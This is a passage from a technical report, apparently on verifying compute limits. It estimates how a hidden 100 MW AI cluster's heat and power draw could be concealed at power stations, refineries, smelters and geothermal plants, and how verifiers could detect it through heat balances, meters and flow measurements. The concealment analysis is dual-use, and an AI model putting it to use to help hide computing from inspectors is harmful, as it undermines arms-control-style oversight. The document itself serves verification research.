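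| Where the energy went at Alliance | Share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace and boiler chimneys, and air coolers | 50% | 730 MW |
| Water coolers | 24% | 360 MW |
| Absorbed by chemical reactions | 7% | 100 MW |
| Lost oil and gas | 6% | 95 MW |
| Hot surfaces | 4% | 55 MW |
| Steam system | 3% | 47 MW |
| Products and wastes | 2% | 26 MW |
| Electrical system | 1% | 13 MW |
| Unexplained | 3% | 39 MW |

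The total is about 1,470 MW, of which roughly 1,230 MW left as heat. Only the 360 MW in the water coolers would do much to hide a cluster's heat. The air coolers, which blow outside air over tubes of hot liquid, could still make a row of extra fans look ordinary. A 100 MW cluster would increase the heat going to water by 28 per cent. If all that water ran in a single stream already warmed by 10 °C, the cluster would warm it by another 2.8 °C, over five times the change at the example power station.

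A refinery's cooling water passes through coolers on many units rather than flowing in a single stream, and the refinery may have several cooling towers. A verifier who measured one tower accurately would still know little about the others. A refinery sends less heat to water than a large power station does, so its advantage as a host is that its heat is hard to add up.

#### Why the account is hard to close

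At a power station, a verifier can compare the fuel going in with the electricity and warm water coming out, but every part of that comparison is more complicated at a refinery.

A refinery makes much of its own fuel, so no supplier's meter records it. By the industry's figures for 1981 in *Industrial Energy Use*, American refineries got 57 per cent of their energy from gas and coke they produced themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 MECS Petroleum Refining Energy Carbon Footprint* (2021) still classes petroleum coke as a by-product fuel. Refinery gas also varies in composition, so a flow meter alone doesn't show how much heat it releases.

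The products contain far more energy than the refinery uses. The usual rule of thumb is that refining ten barrels of oil takes as much energy as one barrel contains, or about 580,000 British thermal units (Btu) per barrel refined. On that basis, the oil entering Alliance carried about 15,200 MW of chemical energy. A verifier would have to start from the fuel burned rather than subtract the energy in the products from the energy in the crude. A 1 per cent error in either of those figures would be about 150 MW, which is more than the cluster's heat.

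Ordinary engineering work also changes a refinery's baseline heat output. Gulf's engineers calculated that Alliance could cut its energy input by 3.7 per cent if it used hot products to warm incoming oil until the products cooled to 149 °C, and by 8.6 per cent if they cooled to 121 °C. Those savings, 54 MW and 126 MW, would reduce the heat going to the coolers. A refinery that made such an improvement could add a 100 MW cluster with little change in its total heat output, and a verifier who relied on an old survey would miss the cluster. Refineries also irregularly vent surplus steam and flare unwanted gas.

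#### What throughput data would add

Knowing how much oil a refinery processes narrows the range considerably. By the rule of thumb, 100 MW is enough to refine about 14,000 barrels a day, or 6.6 per cent of what Alliance handled. A refinery that used that much extra energy without processing more oil would look inefficient for its size.

Extra heat from a refinery wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because refineries vary so much in the energy they use per barrel. A simple plant that only distils oil uses less than one that also cracks and upgrades it, and heavier or more sulphurous crude needs more processing. Even at Alliance, which fits the rule of thumb closely, measured use was 560,000 Btu per barrel, 20,000 below the rule's estimate, a gap that amounts to 52 MW.

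To do better, a verifier would need the daily throughput of each major unit, the type of crude, the amount and heating value of the fuel burned, and the amount of steam and hydrogen each unit used. Morrow, Masanet and Xu built this kind of energy and carbon balance for American refining as a whole, covering twelve processing units and the steam, hydrogen and water systems. They had to model a hypothetical refinery partly because detailed data on real ones were not public.

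The Alliance refinery gives a rough idea of how accurate a survey with full site access could be. The company's own engineers couldn't account for 39 MW, the heat of a cluster of roughly 20,000 to 39,000 H100-equivalents. Meters have improved since 1977, so a modern survey should leave less heat unexplained, but we can't tell how much less from one refinery's heat balance.

Electricity use may reveal a hidden cluster better than heat does. American refineries got only 9 per cent of their energy from electricity in 1981, which would be about 130 MW at a plant like Alliance. The true figure is probably lower, since industry statistics often count the fuel burned at the power station instead of the electricity delivered. A 100 MW cluster would therefore raise the refinery's electricity use by at least three-quarters. The increase would show up on the supplier's meter if the refinery buys its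 electricity, or in its fuel use if it generates its own.

### Geothermal fields

Geothermal plants use steam or hot water from underground. Some send steam straight through a turbine. Others, called binary plants, use the hot water to boil a second fluid with a lower boiling point. Both kinds turn only a small part of the heat into electricity because the source is much cooler than a furnace.

*Efficiency of geothermal power plants* compiles published data from 94 plants and finds an average efficiency of 12 per cent. Chena Hot Springs in Alaska, which runs on water at 73 °C, is 1 per cent efficient, while Darajat in Indonesia reaches 20.7 per cent. *Waste heat rejection from geothermal power stations* notes that a geothermal plant with an efficiency of about 10 per cent can reject four times as much heat per kilowatt of output as a fossil or nuclear station.

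At the average efficiency of 12%, a 100 MW electric plant brings up 833 MW of heat and leaves 733 MW unconverted (100 ÷ 0.12 − 100). Not all of this reaches the cooling system, because many fields produce hot water along with the steam, and operators commonly inject that water back underground with much of its heat still in it. Darajat is a better guide to the cooling load because its wells produce mostly steam. At its efficiency, a 100 MW plant would have 383 MW left over, and nearly all of it would go through the condenser and cooling towers. A realistic load for the towers is therefore between 383 and 733 MW, probably nearer the lower figure.

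#### How much load would look normal

A 100 MW cluster would use all the electricity the plant generates, so nobody could hide one there while still supplying the grid as usual. How much smaller would a cluster have to be?

One yardstick is how much the weather affects a geothermal plant. Akindipe, Witter and Prilliman modelled nine geothermal sites in three climate zones and found that daily and seasonal temperatures affect both steam plants with evaporative cooling and air-cooled binary plants. At AFJET, a small binary plant of 3 MW electric, net output can fall by 36 per cent from winter to summer.

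Suppose a 100 MW air-cooled plant behaved the same way while its wells delivered a constant 833 MW of heat. In summer it would send out 64 MW of electricity and give off 36 MW more heat than in winter. A 36 MW cluster running in winter would produce the same readings, because it would use 36 MW of the plant's electricity and release it as heat. A cluster that size would hold roughly 18,000 to 36,000 H100-equivalents.

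However, 36 MW is towards the high end of what the weather could explain. The figure is scaled up from one small plant, and plants with evaporative cooling vary less because the wet-bulb temperature that limits them changes less than the air temperature. A verifier could also use the seasons to distinguish a cluster from the effect of the weather, since a loss caused by hot weather should disappear in the cold, whereas a cluster runs all year. With a few years of output and air-temperature records, a verifier might notice a constant load much smaller than 36 MW.

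A verifier who knows only the plant's output has to assume an efficiency, which makes the heat estimate less certain. If the efficiency is 11 per cent instead of 12, the unconverted heat is 809 MW. If it is 13 per cent, the unconverted heat is 669 MW. A one-point error therefore shifts the expected heat by about 65 to 75 MW, which is why flow and temperature readings from the wells are so important. The verifier should also ask for both gross and net output. The difference is the electricity the plant uses for its own pumps and fans, and a cluster's consumption could be hidden in it.

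Low output alone is weak evidence that a geothermal plant is diverting electricity to computers. The world's geothermal plants produce on average 67.5 per cent of what they could at full capacity, so a 100 MW plant that delivers only 70 MW is not unusual. But a plant whose output is low because wells are closed also draws less heat from the ground, while a plant that diverts electricity to computers draws the same heat as before.

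#### Hot ground and steam

Geothermal fields also release natural heat, and the amount can change a lot. The New Zealand Geothermal Association's *Wairakei Geothermal System* estimates that the whole Wairakei field had a natural heat flow of 430 MW thermal before development. *Craters of the Moon* (Stewart, 2009) reports that heat output at one thermal area within the field rose from 40 MW to 420 MW by 1964, after the power station started drawing on the reservoir, and later settled at about 200 MW. Both changes are much larger than the heat output of a 100 MW cluster.

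They have been slower in recent decades. Mia, Bromley and Fujimitsu (2012), in *Monitoring heat flux using Landsat TM/ETM + thermal infrared data*, found that the same area's radiated heat fell by about 7 MW between 1990 and 2011. Radiation is only part of the heat that leaves the ground, so this figure can't be compared directly with Stewart's totals.

Ground surveys can be fairly precise, but they take a lot of work. At Ohaaki, another New Zealand field, researchers used 2,563 soil temperature measurements and a statistical model to estimate the surface heat flow at 70 ± 6.4 MW. *Surface heat flow and CO2 emissions within Ohaaki hydrothermal field* compares this with 122 MW before production began, a net fall of 52 MW. Hot springs and pools that dried up account for a loss of about 70 MW, so other parts of the field must have gained about 18 MW. A new warm patch of 10 or 20 MW in such a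 field could therefore have a natural cause.

Steaming ground and hot springs are good cover against someone looking from a distance, but not against someone with access to the plant. They don't warm the water inside a cooling tower, so an inspector who measures the flow and temperature in the tower's pipes can ignore them.

Few geothermal plants discharge a large plume of warm water either. Wairakei's builders put it beside a river in the 1950s to get cooling water, but the NZ Herald reports that siting a station near its steam is now understood to be more efficient. Many American sites are short of water and may need dry or partly dry cooling. A verifier may also have to account for a whole field at once. Wairakei's owner, Contact Energy, linked the field's pipes about twenty years ago so that steam could go to any of three stations, which means a drop in steam at one may only reflect a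 rise at another.

The world's geothermal capacity, about 16,300 MW electric, is also in only 198 fields, an average of 82 MW each. A verifier could plausibly keep records on all of them, which would be much harder to do for every steam power station and refinery.

### The hosts compared

Of the four hosts, the large power station has the most room for a 100 MW cluster's heat, but its accounts are the easiest to check. The refinery comes next, and is probably the better cover if the verifier can't get data on individual units. All the heat figures in the table are calculated, though those for the refinery are based on the Alliance measurements.

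| | Large power station (1,000 MW electric) | Smelter (500,000 tonnes a year) | Refinery (Alliance) | Geothermal plant (100 MW electric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat to water or cooling towers | 2,090 MW thermal | About 33 MW thermal | 360 MW thermal | 383–733 MW thermal |
| 100 MW cluster as a share of that heat | 5% | About 300% | 28% | 14–26% |
| 100 MW cluster as a share of all waste heat | About 5% | 24% | 8% | 14% or more |
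| Steadiness | Good at constant output; varies with pumps and season | Very good, unless it adjusts its load for the grid | Changes with crude, products and equipment | Steady wells, but output varies with the weather |
| Quality of the accounts | Best: few inputs and outputs | Good if the verifier has meter and metal records | Poor: many units and home-made fuel | Fair, if the operator measures the wells |
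| Main obstacle for a 100 MW cluster | Missing electricity | Almost no cooling water | Large rise in electricity use | Takes the plant's whole output |

Size matters more for refineries than for smelters. The largest refineries process over a million barrels a day. By the rule of thumb, a refinery that processed a million would use about 7,100 MW. If it sent the same share of that to water as Alliance did, its coolers would carry about 1,700 MW. A 100 MW cluster would then add 6 per cent, close to its share at the example power station. A smelter twice the size would still have only about 66 MW in its cooling water.

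The choice of host matters less for a 10 MW cluster. At Alliance, it would add about 3 per cent to the heat in the water coolers, a quarter of what Gulf's engineers left unexplained. At the geothermal plant, it would fall well within a summer swing like AFJET's. Even at the smelter, it would raise the electricity bill by little more than 1 per cent, though it would raise the cooling-water heat by 30 per cent.

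## Have data centres already shared a plant's cooling water?

Several data centres and bitcoin mines take electricity from the power station next door, but far fewer seem to share its cooling water. Of the declared sites below, only Google's in Finland is known to put a lot of computer heat into water through another plant's cooling works, and that plant had closed before Google installed its servers.

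### Google's seawater tunnel at Hamina

Google's data centre at Hamina, on the south coast of Finland, occupies the former Summa paper mill. Seawater reaches it through a tunnel that served the mill from the 1950s, according to The Register (2011). The seawater passes through four sets of strainers, then cools a separate stream of water in a heat exchanger, and that water cools the servers.

Google then mixes the warmed seawater with fresh seawater before returning it, so that its temperature is closer to the sea's, as Joe Kava of Google explains in DatacenterDynamics' *Google's Finland data center pioneers new seawater cooling*. Mixing lowers the temperature but removes no heat. If Google mixed in an equal volume, the temperature rise would halve and the flow would double. Multiplying the final temperature rise by the flow through the heat exchangers alone would then miss half the heat.

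The site's permit allows it to take 80 million cubic metres of seawater a year and put 2,200 terajoules of heat into the sea, according to *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi* (Vuorela, 2023), an environmental assessment plan for Google's Finnish subsidiary. That averages 2.5 cubic metres per second and 70 MW of heat, roughly what 35,000 to 70,000 H100-equivalents produce. If the site used both allowances in full, it would warm the water it takes in by about 7 °C. Industrial seawater works can therefore cool servers on the scale this report considers.

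The permit covers only the heat that enters the sea, though, so it doesn't cap the site's computing. Vuorela describes once-through cooling in the first two halls and cooling towers for halls 3 to 7, the last of which Google had not yet built. Towers send much of their heat into the air. Some heat also goes to the town's heating network, as Google describes in *Our first offsite heat recovery project lands in Finland*.

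Outsiders have little other information. A local conservation group, Suomen luonnonsuojeluliiton Kaakkois-Kymen yhdistys, guesses in *Tuike Finland Oy Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi* (2024) that the site already uses as much electricity as the Loviisa nuclear plant produces, around 1,000 MW. The group gives no basis for this figure, which is about 14 times the heat the permit allows into the sea. It also quotes the company's assessment as giving a calculated intake speed of 2.53 metres per second through a single 1.6-metre pipe. This looks like a unit error, since 2.53 is the permitted flow in cubic metres per second. At that flow, the speed would be about 1.3 metres per second.

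Hamina takes its electricity from the national grid, so it shares neither power nor water with a working plant. Similarly, the Start Campus data centre at Sines in Portugal is designed to reuse the seawater works of a coal-fired station that closed in 2021.

### Kalinin and Susquehanna

The Kalinin nuclear plant in Russia has four 1,000 MW reactors and a data centre beside it. Before the data centre opened, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant's operator, Rosenergoatom, expected the data centre to draw about 80 MW of electricity, or 2 per cent of the plant's capacity. If the reactors discard heat at the same rate as the example station, they release about 8,400 MW in total. The data centre's heat would add about 1 per cent to that, so the plant's cooling capacity would hardly be an obstacle.

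The available evidence suggests that the cooling equipment is separate from the plant's. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the local climate would let designers use outside air for much of the year. Rosenergoatom has prepared a 30 MW site at Kalinin for up to 30 containers of computers, and its own containers come with a cooling system, according to Rosatom's *First customers connect their computing equipment to Rosenergoatom's data centre containers*. This is fairly good evidence that the containers are cooled separately, but the main building's cooling remains unconfirmed. The industry directory Data Center Map also lists a 32 MW bitcoin mine within the operator's security perimeter (*Intelion Kalininskaya*), but this mine may overlap with the container site.

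The campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is much larger, with four substations that could supply up to 960 MW, including 200 MW linked to a cryptocurrency facility (World Nuclear News, *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*). Talen, which owns the plant, sold the campus to Amazon in 2024 with a direct electrical connection to the plant. Later that year the federal energy regulator rejected a proposed agreement related to the connection (World Nuclear News, *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*). Tomich (2025) reports in *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal* that a new contract moves away from the co-location arrangement.

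None of this implies a shared water circuit. Susquehanna's two reactors generate about 2,500 MW of electricity and, at the example station's rate, discard about 5,200 MW of heat. A full 960 MW campus would add 18 per cent to that heat, a large extra load for cooling towers on a hot day.

### Bitcoin mining at Greenidge

The fullest public record comes from Greenidge, a 106 MW gas-fired steam power station on Seneca Lake in New York State. Its owner began mining bitcoin there with about 1 MW in 2019 and had about 50 MW, or 17,000 machines, by December 2021, all supplied behind the meter. Greenidge told a US Senate inquiry that the station generated 424,841 MWh in the year to November 2021 and used 272,828 MWh, or 64 per cent, for mining. Those are averages of 48 MW and 31 MW.

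The station cools its condenser with lake water, and Greenidge put the average temperature rise at about 9 °F (5 °C). The permit allows a discharge of up to 134 million US gallons a day, or 5.9 cubic metres per second. At that flow, water warmed by 5 °C carries away 123 MW of heat. The average flow, and therefore the heat, was probably lower, since the station can run fewer pumps or slow them down. If the miners' 31 MW had gone into the same water, it would have warmed it by at least 1.3 °C.

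Accounts differ on whether the mine shared the power station's cooling water. DW reports that the mining computers need massive amounts of water to keep cool, and cites the station's intake from the lake. But Doyle (2022), in *Matter of Sierra Club v Town of Torrey*, a ruling on a challenge to the town's approval of the mine, found that the project "did not involve the use of water from Seneca Lake". Some opponents complained instead about noise from the fans that remove the heat. The ruling is the better evidence because the judge considered the project's plans rather than the whole station's water use.

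The mine can still warm the lake indirectly, because the station burns gas to power the computers and the waste heat from that generation goes into the lake. On a simple proportional split, mining accounted for up to 79 MW of the 123 MW, more than twice the heat of the machines. The split assumes that the station would otherwise have generated only what it sold to the grid. A verifier who finds an unusually warm outfall may therefore have found heat from powering a cluster, even if the cluster's own heat leaves through fans.

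The station's permit limits are too loose to rule out a cluster. *SPDES Final Permit Modification* (Merchant, 2019) lets the outflow be up to 14.4 °C warmer than the intake in summer and 17.2 °C warmer in winter. At full flow, the summer limit allows 354 MW of heat, nearly three times the highest estimate for the 2021 average. All 50 MW of mining heat would have fitted within that limit.

The lawsuits did not settle whether the discharge harms the lake. Doyle ruled that the opponents' evidence about warm water was irrelevant to the mine. A federal judge dismissed a later case about the water permit because state regulators had accepted the station's renewal application as timely and sufficient (Finger Lakes Daily News' *Judge Rules in Favor of Greenidge in Water Permit Case*). A thermal study filed in August 2022 found that the discharge met most, but not all, of the relevant criteria year-round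 (Treichler Law Office's *Water Use Issues at Greenidge Generating Station*).

Greenidge's owner, now called Vulcan, is considering a 14 MW AI facility at the site. The plan is preliminary, and local residents are still asking how the company would cool it (*What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026)). If the facility's heat went into the station's water at full flow, it would warm the water by about 0.6 °C.

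### Geothermal sites

No geothermal plant has been confirmed to share its cooling towers with a data centre, though geothermal plants supply electricity to computing in Iceland and may do so in Kenya. Iceland's data centres mostly buy electricity from the national grid and cool their servers with outside air. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data centre in 2024 that would run on power from the Olkaria geothermal field, with a first phase of about 100 MW. A data centre of that size would need power from several plants or one large one.

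| Site | Computing capacity | Electricity | Cooling | Computer heat in a working host's water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamina | Unconfirmed; permit allows an average of 70 MW thermal into the sea | National grid | Seawater, partly through cooling towers | No, the mill has closed |
| Kalinin | About 80 MW electric planned, plus a 30 MW container site | Nuclear plant | Containers have their own; main building unconfirmed | Probably not for the containers; otherwise unconfirmed |
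| Susquehanna | Up to 960 MW electric | Nuclear plant, under a revised contract | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Greenidge bitcoin mine (2021) | About 50 MW electric | Behind the meter | Fans | No |
| Greenidge AI plan (2026) | 14 MW electric | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Why sharing electricity is easier

The owners of these sites have rarely explained their choice of cooling, so the reasons have to come from the engineering and the rules.

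A cable is much smaller than the pipes that would carry the same power away as heat. Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes 2.4 cubic metres of water per second, nearly as much as Hamina may take from the sea for its whole campus. The pipes, pumps and heat exchangers also have to keep working when the host plant stops for maintenance, or the data centre needs a second cooling system.

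Water use can also affect environmental review. Opponents of the Greenidge mine argued that it belonged in a stricter class of review, which in New York covers projects using more than 2 million gallons of water a day. Doyle rejected this argument because the mine used no lake water. With a 10 °C rise, 2 million gallons a day can carry away only 3.7 MW, so almost any once-through cooling for a large cluster would exceed that threshold. Cooling with fans avoids the problem, but the noise may reach neighbours.

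Separate ownership is probably another obstacle. At Susquehanna, one company runs the reactors and another owns the data centre. A shared water circuit would make each depend on the other's pumps and maintenance, whereas the data centre could draw electricity from the grid if the contract changed.

A government hiding a cluster could own both sites and issue its own permits, so the scarcity of shared cooling among commercial data centres is only weak evidence that a hidden cluster wouldn't use it. But it does mean that a violator would have few working examples to copy and a verifier has no body of normal operating data to compare with.

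### What lawful data centres change for a verifier

As more power stations sell electricity to data centres next to them, servers, transformers and fibre-optic cables at a station stop being suspicious. The verifier then has to establish how much computing is there and whether all of it belongs to the declared data centre.

This also lets an owner cheat in another way, by declaring a data centre but reporting less computing capacity than it holds. At a 1,000 MW campus, a 5 per cent understatement would be 50 MW, enough for 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. Their heat would leave through cooling equipment that is expected at a declared data centre, without using the host plant's water.

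Annual electricity use is a poor check on such a declaration. Epoch AI found that data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so an accurately declared 1,000 MW site might average from 600 to 800 MW. That 200 MW range is four times the size of the understatement. The verifier would need to know how heavily the declared chips were used, or count the chips.

Bitcoin mines make the problem harder because their machines use as much power as AI servers but can't train AI models. Greenidge's 17,000 machines drew about 2.9 kilowatts each, or 49 MW in all. The same supply could run roughly 25,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents if the owner adapted the cooling. If the load stayed the same, neither an electricity meter nor a thermal image would show the change. Vulcan is openly planning a smaller conversion that would replace the existing equipment with modular AI equipment. *Upstate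 NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that New York's environmental regulator said in July 2026 that it had received no new application about the reported change of use.

Mantius (2026) reports in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* that Vulcan's larger plans would also turn the Greenidge site from a net seller of electricity into a net buyer. The verifier would then need meter readings for the electricity the station generates, the electricity crossing the site boundary in each direction, and the electricity supplied to each group of computers.

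Understating the capacity of a declared data centre is probably easier than building a hidden cluster into a host plant's cooling system, at least until inspectors arrive. But declaring a data centre gives the verifier a reason to enter it, whereas a power station with no declared computing may never be inspected. At stations with a lawful data centre, the declaration should therefore include a plan of the cooling pipes as well as a list of chips. Data centres can usually run their own separate cooling, so an undeclared pipe between a computer hall and the host's condenser circuit would be a good reason to inspect both.

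## Would the plant's heat balance reveal the extra load?

A heat balance sets the energy entering a plant against the electricity and heat leaving it. To draw one up, a verifier imagines a boundary around the host plant and counts only the energy that crosses it. A plant running steadily stores almost no energy from one day to the next, so the two sides must match:

fuel or reactor heat + imported electricity = exported electricity + heat to water + heat up the stack + heat to the surroundings

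A nuclear station loses no heat through a stack and little to its surroundings. *Uncertainties in the Anti-neutrino Production at Nuclear Reactors* (Djurcic, Detwiler and colleagues, 2008) reports that a reactor at Diablo Canyon in California produces 3,421 MW of heat and loses 0.65 MW to its surroundings.

A cluster has no term of its own in this equation. It sits inside the boundary, takes in electricity and gives off the same amount of energy as heat. If the operator reports every figure truthfully, the account closes just as well with a cluster as without one, and only the split between electricity and heat changes. A verifier can therefore catch a cluster in two ways. Either the plant looks less efficient than it should be, or its declared figures don't add up. The residual measures the second kind of discrepancy:

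residual = measured heat leaving − (declared fuel or reactor heat + declared imports − declared exports)

### A 100 MW cluster at a nuclear station

In this example, a reactor produces 3,000 MW of heat. The station converts 1,000 MW of it to electricity and discards the other 2,000 MW. The table shows how a 100 MW cluster would change these figures. All the figures are calculated, and they leave out the electricity that the station's own pumps use.

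| | No cluster | Cluster behind the meter | Cluster on its own grid line | Cluster behind the meter, exports kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor heat (MW thermal) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Imports (MW electric) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Exports (MW electric) | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heat to water (MW thermal) | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,300 |

A cluster that draws its power behind the meter raises the heat in the water by 5 per cent but cuts electricity exports by 10 per cent. Electricity is also much easier to measure than the heat in water, since billing meters at this scale are typically accurate to a few tenths of a per cent. Over a year the shortfall in exports is 876,000 MWh, and the grid company has its own record of what it received.

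If the cluster buys its electricity from the grid, the station's exports look normal, but its imports show the extra load. Power stations buy electricity mainly when their own generators are stopped or starting up, so a steady import of 100 MW by a station exporting 1,000 MW would need explaining. A verifier with readings for every line crossing the boundary would find the import without measuring any heat, while one who knew only about the export meter would find 100 MW of unexplained heat in the water.

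The last column shows what happens if the operator raises more steam to replace the electricity the cluster uses. Exports return to normal, but each megawatt of computing now adds three megawatts of heat to the water, because the waste heat from generating the cluster's electricity goes there too, as at Greenidge. A reactor has little room to do this because its licence caps its heat output. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, an operator with better instruments can apply to raise that cap by less than 2 per cent. Two per cent of 3,000 MW thermal would supply only about 20 MW of electricity, but the case in the table needs a 10 per cent increase. Coal- and gas-fired stations have more room because they often run below full power.

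The 2,000 MW here and the 2,090 MW of the earlier example station are both reasonable figures for a 1,000 MW nuclear unit. They differ by 90 MW, nearly the heat of the cluster, so checking for the extra load requires the station's actual readings rather than typical values for a station of its size.

### Low exports can have an innocent cause

A worn turbine converts less of the steam's energy into electricity and leaves more heat for the condenser. The plant then exports less electricity and discharges warmer water, as it would if it were hiding a cluster.

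A meter at the generator's terminals can distinguish a worn turbine from a hidden cluster. The generator would produce only 900 MW with a worn turbine, but still 1,000 MW with a cluster, which would use 100 MW before it reached the grid. The station's own equipment always uses some power too. If it normally takes 50 MW, the cluster would triple the gap between the generator's output and the power sent to the grid, to 150 MW.

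Reported figures for this gap can be badly wrong. *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, which uses 2009 data, left out two plants that seemed to consume more than 30 per cent of their own output and two that seemed to consume a negative amount, which can only be an error in the records. A verifier who finds an odd gap should therefore read the meters before drawing a conclusion from it.

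### Heat rate at coal- and gas-fired stations

Engineers judge a fuel-burning station by its heat rate, the fuel energy it burns for each unit of electricity it sends out. A coal-fired station that burns 2,500 MW of fuel to send out 1,000 MW has a heat rate of 2.5. If a 100 MW cluster cuts the electricity sent out to 900 MW, the heat rate rises by 11 per cent, to 2.78. If the station instead burns 2,750 MW of fuel to keep sending out 1,000 MW, the heat rate rises by 10 per cent, to 2.75. The test therefore works about equally well in both cases, as long as the verifier knows how much fuel the station burned.

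Fuel use can be estimated by measuring the carbon dioxide leaving the stack. EPRI's *A Best Practices Guideline for Understanding and Minimizing Uncertainty* (2015), from a research institute that serves electricity companies, describes a trial at a 40-year-old coal-fired unit of 350 MW electric. The heat rate calculated from the stack monitors was uncertain by about 5 per cent at high load, which at that unit corresponds to a cluster of about 17 MW. EPRI estimates that better practice could reduce the uncertainty to between 2.0 and 2.5 per cent.

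The verifier also has to know what the heat rate should be. The heat rate rises when a station runs at part load, burns wetter coal or has warmer cooling water, and it drifts as equipment wears. A rise of 10 per cent would be large for most of these causes, but 2 or 3 per cent would not.

### Can emissions data check the reported fuel?

Stack measurements of carbon dioxide are a weak check on whether a coal-fired station burns more than it declares. The check relies on a given type of coal releasing a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide for each unit of heat. *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (2013) compared stack measurements with emissions calculated from fuel records. The average difference was 0.7 per cent, but at individual plants the two figures differed by up to about 10.8 per cent either way (two standard deviations). Supplying a 100 MW cluster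 would add about 10 per cent to the fuel burned at a 1,000 MW station, which is within that scatter.

The fuel records were more accurate, with a minimum error that averaged 1.6 per cent. Scales weigh delivered coal to within 0.25 per cent, but stockpile surveys are accurate only to about 5 per cent. Operators calibrate the stack's carbon dioxide sensor every day with bottled gas, but they can't test the flow meter by passing a known volume of flue gas up the chimney. A common certification method also tends to overstate the flow because it ignores the slower gas near the chimney wall. *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions* (Bryant and Johnson, 2017), a presentation from the US measurement institute NIST, shows an even wider scatter of about 20 per cent either way.

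Both sets of American figures come from the operators, and outside estimates are much rougher. Climate TRACE, a coalition that combines satellite images with other data, estimates the annual emissions of individual power stations with an average error of 1.25 million tonnes, according to *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2026). Generating 100 MW for a year releases about 0.82 million tonnes at the average emission rate of the 210 American coal plants, so the average error is as large as the emissions from powering a 150 MW cluster. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* tested the estimates against another dataset for 2019. The AI-based estimates for 65 American plants were right on average but had a standard deviation of 46 per cent, and the estimates for the other 1,726 were on average 50 per cent too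 low.

For gas-fired stations, the gas supplier's meter is a better check than stack monitors for carbon dioxide, which large gas-fired units in the United States rarely use.

Public heat balances already exist for power stations across the United States. In *Withdrawal and Consumption of Water by Thermoelectric Power Plants*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) report, Harris and Diehl (2019) estimated the condenser heat of 1,122 stations from their fuel and electricity, partly to check what operators report about water. The USGS has since published monthly estimates for 1,360 stations from 2008 to 2020. A verifier could compare these estimates with measured flow and temperature, but the estimates alone would not expose a cluster. The method subtracts electricity from fuel heat, so a station with low exports gets a higher estimate of condenser heat.

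### How the errors combine

The heat in cooling water is proportional to both the flow and the temperature rise, so a 1 per cent error in either causes a 1 per cent error in the heat. When the two errors are independent, they partly cancel on average, and engineers combine them as follows:

relative error in heat = √[(relative error in flow)² + (relative error in temperature rise)²]

Suppose a verifier knows the example station's flow to 5 per cent and its 10 °C temperature rise to 0.2 °C, or 2 per cent. The heat is then uncertain by √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 per cent, or 113 MW out of 2,090 MW. If the verifier knows the flow to 1 per cent and the rise to 0.1 °C, the uncertainty falls to 1.4 per cent, or 30 MW.

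Nearly all of the 113 MW uncertainty comes from the flow measurement. Perfect thermometers would reduce it only to 105 MW, so a verifier with a limited budget should improve the flow measurement first. Once the flow is measured to within 1 per cent, the thermometers matter just as much. The temperature rise is the difference between two readings, so keeping its error to 0.1 °C requires each thermometer to be accurate to about 0.07 °C.

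Taking more readings reduces only some types of error. EPRI's *Flow Meter Guideline* (1999) distinguishes precision error, which varies randomly from one reading to the next, from bias, which stays the same throughout a test. Averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of readings. If the whole 113 MW were random, averaging 30 independent daily readings would reduce it to about 21 MW. But if a flow meter always reads 5 per cent low, the heat figure is just as wrong after a year as after a day. Slow drift also counts as bias in a short test.

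Averaging removes most of the error in the carbon dioxide sensors in power station stacks. Each daily calibration may be off by about 10 per cent, but over a year these errors largely cancel, leaving at most 0.8 per cent in the annual total. The flow meters in the same stacks have a bias that a year of hourly readings doesn't remove. *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* attributes less than half of the extra scatter in the stack figures, compared with the fuel records, to this bias and leaves the rest unexplained.

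*Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019) points out that analysts with the right data can correct bias afterwards, but not random error. A constant bias also cancels out when a verifier compares the same plant on two dates.

### How well operators measure condenser flow

Flow errors of 1 per cent are achievable, but only under good conditions. EPRI reviews several methods:

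- **Pitot traverse.** An engineer moves a small pressure probe across the pipe and averages the water's speed at many points. The accuracy is 1 to 2 per cent when the pipe and probe meet the standards.
- **Clamp-on ultrasonic meter.** Sensors outside the pipe time sound pulses travelling with and against the flow. The accuracy is 1 to 1.5 per cent.
- **Dye dilution.** An engineer injects dye at a known rate and measures how dilute it is downstream. Estimates of the error range from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, though the one direct test against a measured volume of water found 3 per cent.

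These figures mostly describe pipes smaller than a large station's main cooling pipes. If four pipes share the example station's 50 cubic metres per second and the water moves at 2.5 metres per second, each pipe is about 2.5 metres across. A clamp-on meter needs a straight run of 5 to 30 pipe diameters upstream, or 12 to 75 metres here. Many stations won't have that much straight, accessible pipe.

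Operators can also calibrate their pumps and then infer the flow from pump speed. Water Online (2019) describes a plan to calibrate pumps by dye dilution, with an expected uncertainty of about 2 per cent. So 1 per cent is close to the best case, and 2 per cent is more realistic for a careful survey. A verifier who has only the pumps' design figures should assume closer to 5 per cent.

*Uncertainty analysis of a combined cycle's circulating water flow rate calculation* reports that engineers at the Hay Road combined-cycle plant in Delaware calculated the condenser's heat from the steam side, to within 0.23 per cent, and divided it by the cooling water's temperature rise to find the water's flow rate. The uncertainty in the flow rate was 0.72 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent at best for a pitot traverse.

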